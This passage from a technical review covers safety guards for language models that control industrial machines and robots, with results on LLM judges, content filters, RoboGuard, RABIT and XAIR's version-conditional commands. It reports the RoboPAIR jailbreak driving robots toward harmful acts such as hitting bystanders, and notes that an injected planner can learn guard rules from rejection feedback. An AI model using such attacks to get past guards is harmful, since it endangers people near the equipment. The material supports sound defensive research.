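| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 33 | 15 of 17 |

The last two columns follow from the accuracies and refusal rates in the paper. The three points that models scored without state were luck, because in each case the model had given different answers to identical prompts.

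Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right 34% of the time, while Mistral Small denied everything and was right 66% of the time. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones. Mistral Small scored higher only because the test has more unsafe cases, and Mistral 7B would have scored higher if the proportions were reversed.

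Once the models had the state, the larger two did fairly well. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 47 of the 50 commands, so it allowed only one unsafe command but would have made the machine almost unusable. Mistral 7B seems to have made some use of the state, though it still allowed 20 of the 33 unsafe commands. It got four pairs right, and tossing a coin for every answer would average 3.75. But coin tosses would also get about as many pairs exactly backwards, allowing the unsafe command and refusing the safe one, and Mistral 7B never did that.

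The researchers also swapped the two states in each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small followed the change in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in 4 and Llama in 1. So the first three models' answers depended on the values themselves. The test cannot show whether the models reasoned from the rules or matched familiar patterns.

When given the rules but not the state, Qwen gave no usable verdict on 37 of the 50 questions and Llama gave none on 15. Some of these replies mentioned missing values, which is arguably the best response. The instructions allowed only "allow" and "deny", so the test can't separate sensible caution from badly formatted output. A judge in a factory should have a third answer, "defer", which would pass the command to a component that can read the state.

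An ordinary program that applied the rules to the state values got all 15 pairs and all 50 questions right, which was inevitable because the same rules had defined the right answers. The result confirms that the inputs contained enough information to decide every case, but it does not show that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

The test is also small, with only 15 pairs. The researchers wrote the commands and all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real controller. They scored written replies and sent nothing to any equipment. Every state value was complete, current and clearly named, whereas a real plant may supply hundreds of readings, some late or false. Larger models would probably score higher on the same pairs, but the test doesn't show how they would handle messier inputs.

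### What content filters catch

Many developers screen requests with a content filter, a model trained to flag harmful text. Taukoor and colleagues ran two such filters, Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, on 209 commands. The filters received no rules or machine state.

| Type of command | Flagged by Llama-Guard 3 | Flagged by Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | 53 of 87 | 85 of 87 |
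| Value outside the allowed range | 4 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| Claims someone's approval | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Breaks an interlock in some states | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| Harmless under normal conditions | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

Llama-Guard missed all 28 commands in the interlock group. Granite Guardian flagged 12 of them, but it flagged a larger share of the harmless commands, so an operator can't learn anything about the interlocks from its flags. Granite Guardian was much better at catching requests to bypass a protection, because the danger is clear from their wording.

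Out-of-range values fall between these cases because the command contains the number and the judge needs only the permitted range. Mistral 7B refused 32 of the 35 out-of-range commands when given the rules, and 8 without them.

The same model also translated requests into controller changes. With no safety instruction, it proposed an action for 123 of 132 hazardous requests. When told to refuse unsafe requests, it still proposed an action for 83. The instruction worked well for requests with out-of-range values, where the count fell from 30 to 7, but the model still proposed an action for all ten requests that merely claimed someone's approval.

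### A model that plans a route out of a fault

A language model can also plan, leaving another component to check the plan. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, gave models a finite-state machine and asked for a path from a fault state to normal operation. Each machine was a list of numbered states, with the states that could follow each one. Their system works in a loop:

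1. An action agent proposes a path.
2. A simulation agent follows the path and checks that the machine permits each step.
3. If a step is illegal, a validation agent reports where the path failed.
4. A reprompting agent adds this to the prompt, and the action agent tries again, up to five times.

Vyas and Mercangöz generated the machines at random, with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions. They report a total of 180 machines, but their results list ten sizes with 20 machines each, which would make 200.

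| Model | First path legal, average over the ten sizes | Legal path within five retries, average | First path legal, largest machines | Legal path within five retries, largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% | 25% | 30% |

The retries corrected all the remaining errors of the two OpenAI models but helped Llama very little. The new prompts told the models to avoid paths they had already tried, yet most retries repeated an earlier path. Vyas and Mercangöz consider this a failure to follow instructions. On the smallest machines, only 75% of GPT-4o mini's first paths were legal and all of its final paths were, but the average number of retries is given as zero, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

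Ordinary software can do this task easily without a language model. Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from its starting point, always finds the shortest legal path if there is one, and takes far less than a second for 300 transitions. GPT-4o took about 3 to 4 seconds, and its paths were on average up to half a step longer than the shortest. The experiment is still useful for measuring whether a language model can follow a transition table.

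A legal path may also be unsafe. The numbered states do not represent any particular equipment, and because the model chooses every transition, the test leaves out uncontrollable events such as a rising level.

What the system does when every retry fails matters more for safety than the number of retries. In this experiment, it selected the last path anyway, which for Llama was illegal on 14 of the 20 largest machines. A system controlling real equipment would have to refuse the path and keep the equipment safe by other means. The general design in the same paper does this by handing control to a conservative fallback or a human operator. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier version of the loop, which also stops at a fixed number of attempts.

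Detailed feedback helps a planner that is working as intended, but if an attacker controls the planner through prompt injection, each rejection report reveals part of the rule the attacker has to get around. Limiting retries reduces how much the attacker can learn, and repeated rejections should probably alert an operator.

Success rates on working automation are lower than GPT-4o's perfect score on abstract machines. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that 88% of the sequences that language-model agents planned for a modular production system ran successfully and achieved their goal. That rate may be good enough for a planner if something reliably prevents the other 12% from causing damage.

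### Controlling two heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz also had language models try to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan constantly cooled one of them. One check tested whether a proposal would bring the average closer to the target, and another tested whether each heater's power stayed between 0 and 0.3 watts. A failed check sent the proposal back for revision.

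On the real heaters, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so new readings conflicted with the model's predictions. This led to more revisions and longer delays. A conventional controller was off target by 0.76 degrees on average, compared with 1.03 degrees for GPT-3.5. For repeatable tests, the researchers moved to a simulation and paused it for 30 seconds at each decision. A real process can't be paused, and at the mixing tank's faster inflow of 2% per second, a 34-second delay would raise the level by 68 percentage points.

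The language models also made mistakes about physics. One ignored heat losses. In another case, a model divided the power equally and overheated the heater that was already hotter. A check on the average temperature can miss this because the average can be on target while one heater is far too hot. Compared with the physical equations, a model's prediction was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. A planner's own prediction is therefore weak evidence that its plan is safe, and the check should use a separate model of the equipment.

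### Fixed checks in process plants

Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, lets a language model observe a plant and propose actions, while deterministic software decides what happens to each proposal. The model receives the plant's current control-system states, recent measurements and operating procedures. The software uses the piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing of the plant's pipes, valves and sensors. It checks whether the equipment in the proposal exists and can be operated, whether the action fits the position the equipment takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. Each scenario also has its own list of forbidden actions.

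The tests covered five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The language model was run 50 times, and 10% to 70% of the runs contained an unsafe proposal, depending on the scenario. The checks caught every invalid proposal in the categories they covered. They also caught all the errors in a separate set of 43 proposals that Schall wrote to test them.

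The high rate of unsafe proposals is a strong argument against connecting such a model directly to a plant. The perfect detection rate is less informative because it covers only structural errors and actions on the forbidden list, not harmful actions that are physically possible but missing from the list. Only missed violations lower the rate, so a checker that rejected every proposal would also score 100%.

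*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing an AI system's advice before anyone acts on it. Each test case supplies the plant's state, its alarms, flags for unreliable sensors, the relevant procedure and the AI system's level of authority. The AI system returns a structured recommendation with its evidence. No recommendation reaches a real plant, although the evaluation may simulate the consequences. Engineers write the rules in a plant profile, and the first release has profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column.

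The evaluation applies five pass-or-fail checks on whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the hazard is understood well enough, the action is permitted and the physical consequences are acceptable. A recommendation that fails any of them gets no score, so good marks elsewhere can't hide a dangerous fault. Permission to act has a weight of 0.20 in the overall score for recommendations that pass. With a weighted average alone, an otherwise perfect recommendation that exceeded the AI system's authority would still score 0.80.

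The framework also treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper answers, which the allow-or-deny test lacked. In one distillation case, the AI system lacks the authority to act and must refer the decision to someone else. An AI system's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance if the evidence deteriorates, but the system can't expand it by claiming that a stronger action is necessary.

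Misra and colleagues report no model scores and list runs with frontier models as future work, so the framework does not yet show which models give acceptable advice. It is also unclear how well the format would suit a very different plant, because both profiles come from the same project.

### When a language model writes the rules

Some guards use a language model to turn general rules into precise ones, and ordinary software to do the checking. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such guard, RoboGuard, built for a wheeled robot whose planner runs on GPT-4o. The designer writes three broad rules about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The robot maintains a map of the regions it can enter and the objects and people in them.

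A separate copy of GPT-4o applies the rules to the map and writes formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. For example, a formula can forbid the robot to enter a region where a person is standing. This copy never receives the user's request, which makes it harder to manipulate. The software then converts the formulas into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the software allows it. Otherwise, the software substitutes a plan that satisfies the formulas.

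Ravichandran and colleagues attacked the system with RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites harmful requests until a robot's language model complies. The requests included blocking an emergency exit and hitting a bystander. In 210 tests on simulated maps per attack, the attacks succeeded 92.3% of the time without the guard and 2.3% with it. All the harmless tasks still worked. An attacker with access to the guard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time.

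They also tested 35 harmful requests on a real robot. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without the guard and never with it. They attribute the guard's better result here than in simulation to the simulated scenarios being harder. But 35 attempts are too few to show a difference, since the 2.3% success rate from simulation would produce less than one success on average.

RoboGuard's plans provably satisfy its formulas, so attacks succeed when a formula is wrong or missing. Some scenarios required GPT-4o to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one experiment, removing GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. The guard also depends on an accurate map. When the researchers told the robot to find and hit a person, it could explore freely at first because the map contained no people. The guard blocked the collision once the robot had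 added a person to its map.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds state checks from written laboratory rules. A fine-tuned language model turns each rule into a structured record, which ordinary software converts into a monitor. Given a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, for example, the model should extract the two substances, the relevant actions (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition that the receiving container must not hold an incompatible substance, and the response (blocking the action). The monitor tracks each container's contents, volume and temperature, and the robot's movements.

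The tests ran in a simulated laboratory, with rules from sources that were absent from the model's training data.

| Who or what converted the rules | Unsafe events | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned 8-billion-parameter model | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Simple text-pattern program | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Untuned 72-billion-parameter model | 32.4% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model with extra constraints | 23.8% | 6.2% |

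The improvement from 39.5% to 23.8% compares two sets of monitors, so it does not measure the effect of having monitors rather than none. The text-pattern program beat the untuned model, which was the same size as the fine-tuned one. This suggests that general language ability helps little without training on the task. The best system extracted a condition that exactly matched the human annotators' version only 23.1% of the time. Some inexact versions may work just as well, but the remaining unsafe events show how much a good enforcement mechanism can miss when its rules are incomplete. In a real laboratory, having a person review the structured records before anyone turns on the monitors would be safer.

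### Rules from the people who use the equipment

The robot guard RABIT checks commands from Python programs that researchers write. It contains no language model, but it would work the same way on commands from an AI system. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe it in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024). They developed it with a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, where a programmer had once left out the command to open a glass door, and the door broke.

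RABIT tracks state variables such as whether a device's door is open and whether an arm is holding something. Every action has preconditions and expected results. For example, a device's door must be open before the arm enters. If a precondition fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. After each permitted action, it reads the state of all the devices again and compares it with the expected state. If the two differ, which suggests a malfunction, RABIT also stops the experiment.

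Wattoo and colleagues collected the rules from three months of recorded commands, from checks in existing programs, and from the laboratory's researchers. When the recordings conflicted with the researchers' rules, the team kept the researchers' rules. Eleven rules are general enough for most automated laboratories, and four are specific to this one, such as the rule that a container must hold a solid before anyone adds liquid.

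In the first round of tests, the team deliberately broke each rule, either in a simulator or on a cheap copy of the laboratory with two small robot arms and cardboard equipment. RABIT detected every violation. Then a collaborator, acting as an inexperienced programmer, introduced bugs into the programs. RABIT caught all the mistakes involving the dosing device's door. But when one arm moved towards a spot near the other, the arms collided and RABIT raised no alarm.

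The two arms had no shared coordinate system. Converting their positions to a common one gave an average error of 3 centimetres, too much for arms working close together. The team instead added rules that let only one arm move at a time, or that put an imaginary wall between the two workspaces. These rules slow the work somewhat, but the guard can check them without accurately measuring the distance between the arms.

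The basic checks added only 0.03 seconds to each command. Simulating the arm's whole movement added about 2 seconds, mainly because the simulator had to run its graphical display. The team plans to bypass the display in normal use.

*LabEvolver* (2026) puts a similar gate between an AI agent that runs laboratory experiments and the equipment. The gate checks whether each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible in the current state. For example, it stops the agent from picking up a pH meter while the robot arm is holding a test tube. The gate blocks refused commands from reaching the equipment and returns a structured explanation that the agent can use to plan again.

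### Judge, planner and gate

Relying on a language model for the final safety decision is risky even when it has the machine's state. With perfect inputs, the best model in the paired test allowed one of 33 unsafe commands. At that rate, if a planner sent 1,000 commands and 100 were unsafe, about three unsafe commands would get through. A stronger model may well miss fewer, but if the rules are already machine-readable, an ordinary program can apply them without such errors and give the same answer every time. A language model is more useful for checking requests whose danger lies in the wording, or as a second check that can block a command but can't override the program's refusal.

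More planner mistakes are tolerable as long as the gate refuses bad plans and the machine can wait safely for a better one. Frequent mistakes still matter, because if a planner proposes something unsafe in 70% of runs, a hazard missing from the gate's rules will probably come up sooner. Improving both the planner and the gate therefore helps, but only the gate should decide whether a command takes effect.

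The gates themselves failed mostly because they lacked a rule or some information about the machines' state. RoboGuard had no formula for some dangerous objects, and RABIT had no accurate distance between its two arms. Designers can easily test the rules they wrote, but will struggle to test for hazards they overlooked. RABIT's most informative result came from a collaborator who edited the programs freely. An AI planner could serve the same purpose if it ran against a simulator for long enough.

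Most model scores here come from small open-weight models or from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer frontier models would probably do better as judges and planners. A fair test of them would use paired states, allow "defer" as an answer, and use rules written by people who did not help build the guard.

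## When the state changes between the check and the action

A gate with complete rules and accurate readings can still let a bad command through, because the machine's state may change after the check. D'Agati and colleagues call this the execution gap. In their main example, a conveyor stands still while an assembly station waits, and a planner built on a language model decides to restart the conveyor and pick the next part. While the command waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command was right when the planner chose it and is still well formed when it reaches the controller, but it could now start the conveyor while the operator is reaching into it.

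### From decision to effect

The restart command, RESUME, depends on two conditions: the line is in RUN mode and the robot's gripper is open. (The mode is separate from the conveyor's motion, so the conveyor can stand still while the line is in RUN.) The command passes through five moments:

1. Decision, t_d: the planner chooses RESUME.
2. Validation, t_v: the guard checks the command's age and conditions for the first time.
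3. Last check, t_ℓ: the guard checks again, just before it lets the command go.
4. Release, t_m: a gateway sends the command towards the controller.
5. Effect, t_a: the controller starts the conveyor.

In symbols,

t_d < t_v ≤ t_ℓ < t_m ≤ t_a

A release is stale if, when the gateway sends the command, the command's conditions no longer hold or its deadline has passed. An effect is stale if the conditions are false in the controller's memory when the conveyor starts. A release that is not stale can still have a stale effect, because the operator may press pause while the command is on its way.

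Someone can also undo a change before the command takes effect. If the operator pauses the line and then resumes it, both conditions hold again when RESUME arrives, so the command isn't stale. But the line stopped in the meantime, perhaps with a tool left on the belt, and the factory may want a new decision before anything restarts. D'Agati and colleagues call an action that ignores such an interruption a history violation.

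In computer security, the general problem is called "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes it in language-model agents, which may read a calendar in one step and act in the next as if nothing had changed.

The problem can occur without an AI system or an attacker. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it caused a large outage in October 2025. Several copies of a program updated the network addresses of a database service, and each copy checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy then ran into unusual delays, and its old plan overwrote a newer one that another copy had applied in the meantime. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint, and engineers had to repair the system by hand. Repeating the check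 as part of each write would have prevented the overwrite.

How often a machine changes state while a command waits depends largely on how long the wait is. D'Agati and colleagues analysed the production log of a job shop. Fewer than 1% of decisions went out of date within a minute, but 14% did if they were made at the moment a machine fell idle. Within an hour, between 5% and 43% did, depending on when the plant makes its decisions. The log covers only one plant and cannot show changes over less than a minute. Language models seldom take an hour to respond, but in *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents* (2026), one planner call in twenty took more than 43 seconds. A command that needs a person's confirmation could easily wait much longer.

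### Why checking a copy leaves a gap

D'Agati and colleagues built a guard called XAIR, which checks commands against a central store of plant data. The controller holds the original value of the line mode and orders all changes to it. The store has only a copy, which the controller updates over the network.

Suppose the copy lags the controller by 5 milliseconds, the last check comes 3 milliseconds before the command's release, and the command needs another 4 milliseconds to take effect. By the time the conveyor starts, the line mode used in the last check is 12 milliseconds old. If the operator pauses the line in that time, the guard can't detect the pause before the conveyor starts. Faster software and a faster network would shorten this interval but can't eliminate it as long as the check uses a copy and comes before the effect.

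A guard's speed can be misleading. Of the guards in the group's tests that checked the conditions, the fastest used a local copy that it never refreshed, and it released every outdated command. XAIR was the slowest in the same comparison and released none.

XAIR can also check a command and record its authorization in a single operation in the store, called an atomic commit. Every update to the store then falls either before or after the authorization. This gives investigators an exact record, which they can use to find commands whose conditions changed after the commit. It doesn't shorten the gap between the check and the action, because the command still has to travel to the controller.

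The gap between check and action closes only if the controller makes the last check itself, in the same scan that starts the action. A PLC holds its inputs constant during a scan, as *K-ESBMC* (2026) and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) both describe. If the program checks the line mode and starts the conveyor in one scan, the input values in the controller's memory cannot change between the two steps.

The physical state can still change during a scan. If someone breaks a light beam just after the PLC has read its inputs, the program can start the motor because it doesn't read the inputs again until the next scan. A check in the scan therefore doesn't replace a safety circuit that cuts the power directly.

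### The interlock and the version number

An ordinary interlock in the controller executes RESUME only if the line is in RUN at that moment. This prevents the conveyor from starting on a paused line. But if the operator has paused and resumed the line, it is back in RUN, so the interlock executes the command and the conveyor starts.

Alternatively, the controller keeps a version number for the line mode and raises it at every change. If the number is 7 when XAIR makes its last check, XAIR attaches a 7 to the command, and the controller executes the command only if its own number is still 7. A pause raises the number to 8 and a resume to 9, so the controller refuses the command even though the line is running again. D'Agati and colleagues call this a version-conditional command. The planner doesn't need to communicate with the controller or find out the number, because XAIR reads it from the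 store together with the line mode.

| What happens after XAIR's last check | Interlock | Version-conditional command |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Execute | Execute |
| Operator pauses the line | Refuse | Refuse |
| Operator pauses and resumes the line | Execute | Refuse |

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software agents. Under that rule, a call that changes state must match the current revision of its target when the system dispatches the call.

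Whether the stricter check is worth having depends on the machine. If the mixing tank's drain opens and closes while a "heater on" command is waiting, an interlock on the level and the drain is probably enough, because the heater is safe whenever both conditions hold. The stricter check makes more sense on a conveyor that people reach into, where an interruption may mean that someone has changed something the sensors don't measure.

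Neither check helps if the list of conditions sent with a command omits the one that matters. When the test program left the line mode off this list, XAIR released the command after every pause. The operator can prevent this by making certain conditions mandatory for each type of action. XAIR then adds them to every command of that type, and the AI system can't remove them.

### What the guarantee assumes

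The version-conditional command rules out stale effects only under five assumptions:

1. The controller is the only component that writes the state in question.
2. The version advances whenever a value that the conditions use changes, and ideally at no other time.
3. The copy in the store carries each state together with its version number.
4. The controller never reuses a version number while a command might still carry it, even after a restart.
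5. The check and the effect happen in one scan, and "effect" means the start of the action.

The fourth assumption is easy to violate. The PLC program in the group's tests starts counting from zero after every restart, and its counter wraps around after about 327 seconds. Nobody restarted a controller during the tests, and the commands expired long before the counter could repeat, so the results are still valid. A factory would need a counter that keeps its value through restarts and takes longer to repeat than any command stays valid.

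Checking the version number guards only against state changes that happen before the action starts. If the operator pauses the line a second after the conveyor starts, the check has already passed, and the controller's ordinary logic has to stop the conveyor.

The first assumption becomes a problem when a command depends on several systems. For example, RESUME might require a particular product recipe, which the factory's production-management software controls. The controller can compare the version of the line mode, but it has only a copy of the recipe, so it can miss a late change to the recipe. Preventing all such errors would require a transaction across all the systems, which XAIR doesn't provide.

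### How wide the gap was in tests

D'Agati and colleagues tested XAIR on six arrangements of computers. One was a single server, and another was the same server with processor cores reserved for each component. A third put each component in its own container with an artificial network delay. Two used separate machines, linked by a wide-area network in one and by Wi-Fi in the other. The last was a single embedded board, either a Raspberry Pi 4 or a VisionFive 2.

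In the main controller test, an emulated controller with a 10-millisecond scan owned the line mode. The test program submitted RESUME and wrote a pause at the controller up to 200 milliseconds later. In some trials it also resumed the line shortly afterwards. These are the results with containers, when XAIR rechecked each command just before release:

| Check at the controller | Started on a paused line (pause only) | Started on a paused line (pause and resume) | Started after the resume |
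|---|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The controller executed every valid command in the control trials. The zeros follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge, and confirm that the version number arrives intact. The 567 failures represent about half of the pauses tested, but that rate depends on when the test program wrote the pauses, so it may not hold in a factory.

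With containers, at least half of the pauses escaped when they came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. The range was 20 to 40 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 160 to 200 over the wide-area network, where 200 was the longest delay tested. The gap between XAIR's check on the store and the release was much shorter, typically 1 to 2 milliseconds with containers and about 4 on the embedded boards. Most of the danger therefore came from the lag between the controller and the store, and from the time the command took to travel.

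The group repeated the test with OpenPLC, a software PLC that runs standard PLC programs. Without a check at the controller, about one in six commands acted on a paused line. With either check, none of 180 commands did. The "effect" in this test was a number written to a register, and no motor turned.

XAIR is fast enough for commands from language models. It validated 148 to 168 commands per second on one core of an embedded board, taking about 6 milliseconds for each, and 909 to 956 per second on reserved server cores.

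None of this certifies physical safety, and D'Agati and colleagues don't claim it does. All the controllers were software without wired sensors or actuators, and nobody has yet tried the method with a physical PLC on a factory network. XAIR checks whether the stated conditions still hold. The safety PLC or the robot's safety controller must still limit force, protect against collisions and provide certified stops. The prototype also doesn't authenticate the systems that send commands or update the store, so an intruder could write "RUN" into the stored copy.

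### How often a version refuses a good command

A guard that refuses a command whenever the version has changed will also refuse some valid commands. Let λ be the average number of updates per second that raise the version number, and let Δ be the time in seconds between the two readings of it. If the updates arrive at random, the chance that none falls in the gap is e^(−λΔ), so the chance of refusing a valid command is

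1 − e^(−λΔ)

With 100 relevant updates a second arriving at random and a gap of 10 milliseconds, λΔ is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the guard refuses 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, of valid commands. If the updates instead arrive exactly every 10 milliseconds, one always falls in the gap, and the guard refuses every command.

An engineer can reduce Δ with faster equipment, but it usually helps more to reduce λ by limiting which changes raise the version number. A global version changes when any state in the store changes, a read-set version changes only when a value used by the command's conditions changes, and a predicate-truth version changes only when one of those conditions becomes true or false.

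The mixing tank's "heater on" command requires a level of at least 20% and a closed drain. Suppose the level is 60% when XAIR validates the command.

| Change before the last check | Global version | Read-set version | Predicate-truth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading on another tank changes | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| The level reading goes from 60% to 61% | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| The drain opens and closes again | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

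In the container tests, a program made updates unrelated to the command. The global version refused 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. On the embedded boards, where the gap between check and action was longer, it refused 95% to 99% at 100 updates a second. The read-set and predicate-truth versions refused none. The better-fitting of the formula's two forms, random or regular, came within about 7 percentage points of the measured rates on most testbeds and within 13 on the boards, where its estimates were mostly too low.

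Read-set versions work well for values that seldom change, such as a line mode, but badly for continuous readings. The group replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig and required the pressure to stay below a threshold, which it always did. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, the read-set version refused 37% of commands, as many as the global version. The predicate-truth version again refused none.

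Predicate-truth versions take more work, because the store must re-evaluate every affected condition at each update. With 10,000 registered conditions and 100 updates arriving each second, the store could apply only 4.9 updates a second in one data layout and 10.8 in a better one. Updates then wait in a queue, and a change can't block a command until the store has applied it. The store must also receive every intermediate state, because if the drain opens and closes between two reports, no version will change.

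The same choice arises inside the controller. In one test, the controller owned three fast-changing variables besides the line mode. With a single version number covering all four, 37% of valid commands never ran when the three variables together changed 60 times a second, and none ran at 300 changes a second. With a version number for the line mode alone, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands at any rate of change. Both arrangements detected every pause that the test program had undone, so the shared number gave no extra protection.

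### Stops and the commands they overtake

XAIR exempts stops from these checks because a refused stop can be more dangerous than an unnecessary one. The operator's policy assigns every type of action to a class. If the class is "stop", XAIR requires only that the command is well formed, so an old timestamp, a false condition or an unavailable store can't block it. The AI system can't assign its own commands to this class, so it can get the exemption only by requesting a stop.

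If a RESUME is already waiting in XAIR when a stop goes out, it could restart the conveyor immediately afterwards. XAIR therefore records the time of each stop and allows any other command for the same equipment only if no stop has occurred since the decision to issue that command. D'Agati and colleagues call this a fence.

To test the fence, they delayed a RESUME for 40 milliseconds at its last check and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after the RESUME. Without the fence, XAIR released the RESUME after the stop in 238 of 330 trials when it rechecked commands before release, and in 245 of 330 when it used an atomic commit. With the fence, this never happened in either set of 330 trials.

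The fence can't stop a command that has already been sent, and it covers only one piece of equipment under one running copy of XAIR. It also depends on the operator to classify which commands are stops. An unclassified stop goes through the usual checks and may fail them, while a "resume" wrongly classified as a stop skips them all. Emergency stops don't pass through XAIR and keep their separate safety circuit.

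### Giving an approval a limited lifetime

A guard that can't get a version number from the controller can at least limit how long an approval lasts. Industrial equipment already does this in a simple form. DNP3, a communication protocol common in electricity networks, lets a control station select an output and then operate it with a second message. According to Rockwell Automation's *Application Layer settings*, the controller cancels the selection if the second message doesn't arrive within a set time, 10 seconds by default.

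XAIR also lets each command declare a maximum age. When the planner and the guard run on different computers, the guard should allow for differences between their clocks. If the clocks may differ by 50 milliseconds and the limit is 2 seconds, the guard should reject any command that appears older than 1.95 seconds. The limit must also exceed the normal transport delay. In one of the group's network tests it didn't, and XAIR revoked valid commands.

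A fixed limit ignores how close the machine is to danger. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, propose the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which calculates a separate lifetime for each approval. It uses the distance m between a measured value and its safety limit, and a running average v of how much the value has recently changed per control step. The lifetime in steps is

T = min(T_max, m / max(v, v_min))

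where T_max caps the lifetime and v_min prevents a value that has briefly stopped moving from giving an unlimited one. The average gives the latest change a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. The shield lets an approved action through only if m is above zero and the observation behind the approval is no more than T steps old. Otherwise it applies a fallback. The age starts when the sensor takes the reading, so it includes the time the judge needs to decide.

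In the mixing tank example, again with illustrative numbers, "heater on" at a level of 60% has a margin of 40 percentage points. If the level has been changing by 2 points per step, the approval lasts 20 steps. At a level of 24%, it would last only 2 steps.

Shraga and colleagues tested the shield on five simulated computing systems, including a wireless sensor network and a job dispatcher. Actions took effect eight steps after the check. By then, 3.4% to 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong without the shield, depending on the system, compared with 0% to 1.8% with it.

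A low rate could also come from refusing too much, which could lower performance. Shraga and colleagues measured performance only in the sensor network simulator. The shield's average reward there was −960 (higher is better), the same as with no time check. A version that used only the margin averaged −1,050, and a fixed time limit averaged −1,200.

The approvals in these tests came from a program that applied the correct rule. In a separate test, four language models acted as judges on the sensor network, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were wrong eight steps later. Some of those actions were already wrong when approved, so the figures include errors of judgement as well as errors caused by delay. Nobody has yet tested the shield together with a language-model judge.

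Shraga and colleagues say the shield is a heuristic, and a sudden change can defeat it. Suppose the tank's level has stayed near 60%, changing by an average of 0.1 points per step, and someone then opens a large drain that removes 5 points per step. The formula gives 400 steps, or T_max if that is lower, but the level will reach 20% in 8. One step later, the average has risen only to 0.59, so the formula still gives 59 steps when 7 remain.

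It also has nothing to measure in the conveyor example, because a line is either running or paused and doesn't approach a limit gradually. Version numbers suit sudden changes like that one and calculated lifetimes suit values that drift, so a factory with both kinds of condition could reasonably use both. If an accurate model of the machine is available, *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) offers a stronger alternative, which computes shields that remain safe when their input data arrive late.

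Every time limit needs a fallback for when it runs out, and the fallback has its own risks. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, tested a mobile robot whose language model can reason for most of a minute while people walk nearby. The robot may keep following its old plan for a period based on predictions of the pedestrians' movements and its own deviations. When the model answers, the robot adopts the new route only if it passes a fresh check for walls and people. The robot never hit anyone while moving. After it stopped, however, pedestrians who never gave way walked into it in 23% of offline missions and 32% of live ones.

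## How the sensed state comes to be wrong

Version numbers and time limits protect against readings that have gone out of date, but not against readings that were wrong when they were taken. A jammed level sensor can report 60% every second, each time with a new timestamp, while the tank empties.

A false reading can do damage in three ways on the mixing tank, even if every entry in the guard's table is correct:

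| Level reading | Real level | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | The AI system sends "heater on" and the guard allows it | The heating element runs in air |
| 1% | 96% | The AI system sends "open drain" and the guard refuses it, because the sensed state is Empty | The tank stays dangerously full |
| 97% for a moment | 60% | The guard detects a high-level fault and the PLC opens the drain | A good batch goes down the drain |

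The last row assumes the improved tank, which has a separate state for high-level faults in which the PLC drains the tank automatically. In this case, the AI system has sent no command. The false reading starts the harmful transition, and the guard's own fault response carries it out.

### How the tank's guard loses track

The simplest cause is a stuck sensor, such as a float that jams on its rod. A stuck sensor is hard to detect while the tank is in Ready, because the real level is constant too. In Filling, a constant reading is suspicious because the level should rise at 0.5% per second, or 10 percentage points in 20 seconds. A guard that compares the reading with the expected rise can enter Fault long before the tank overflows.

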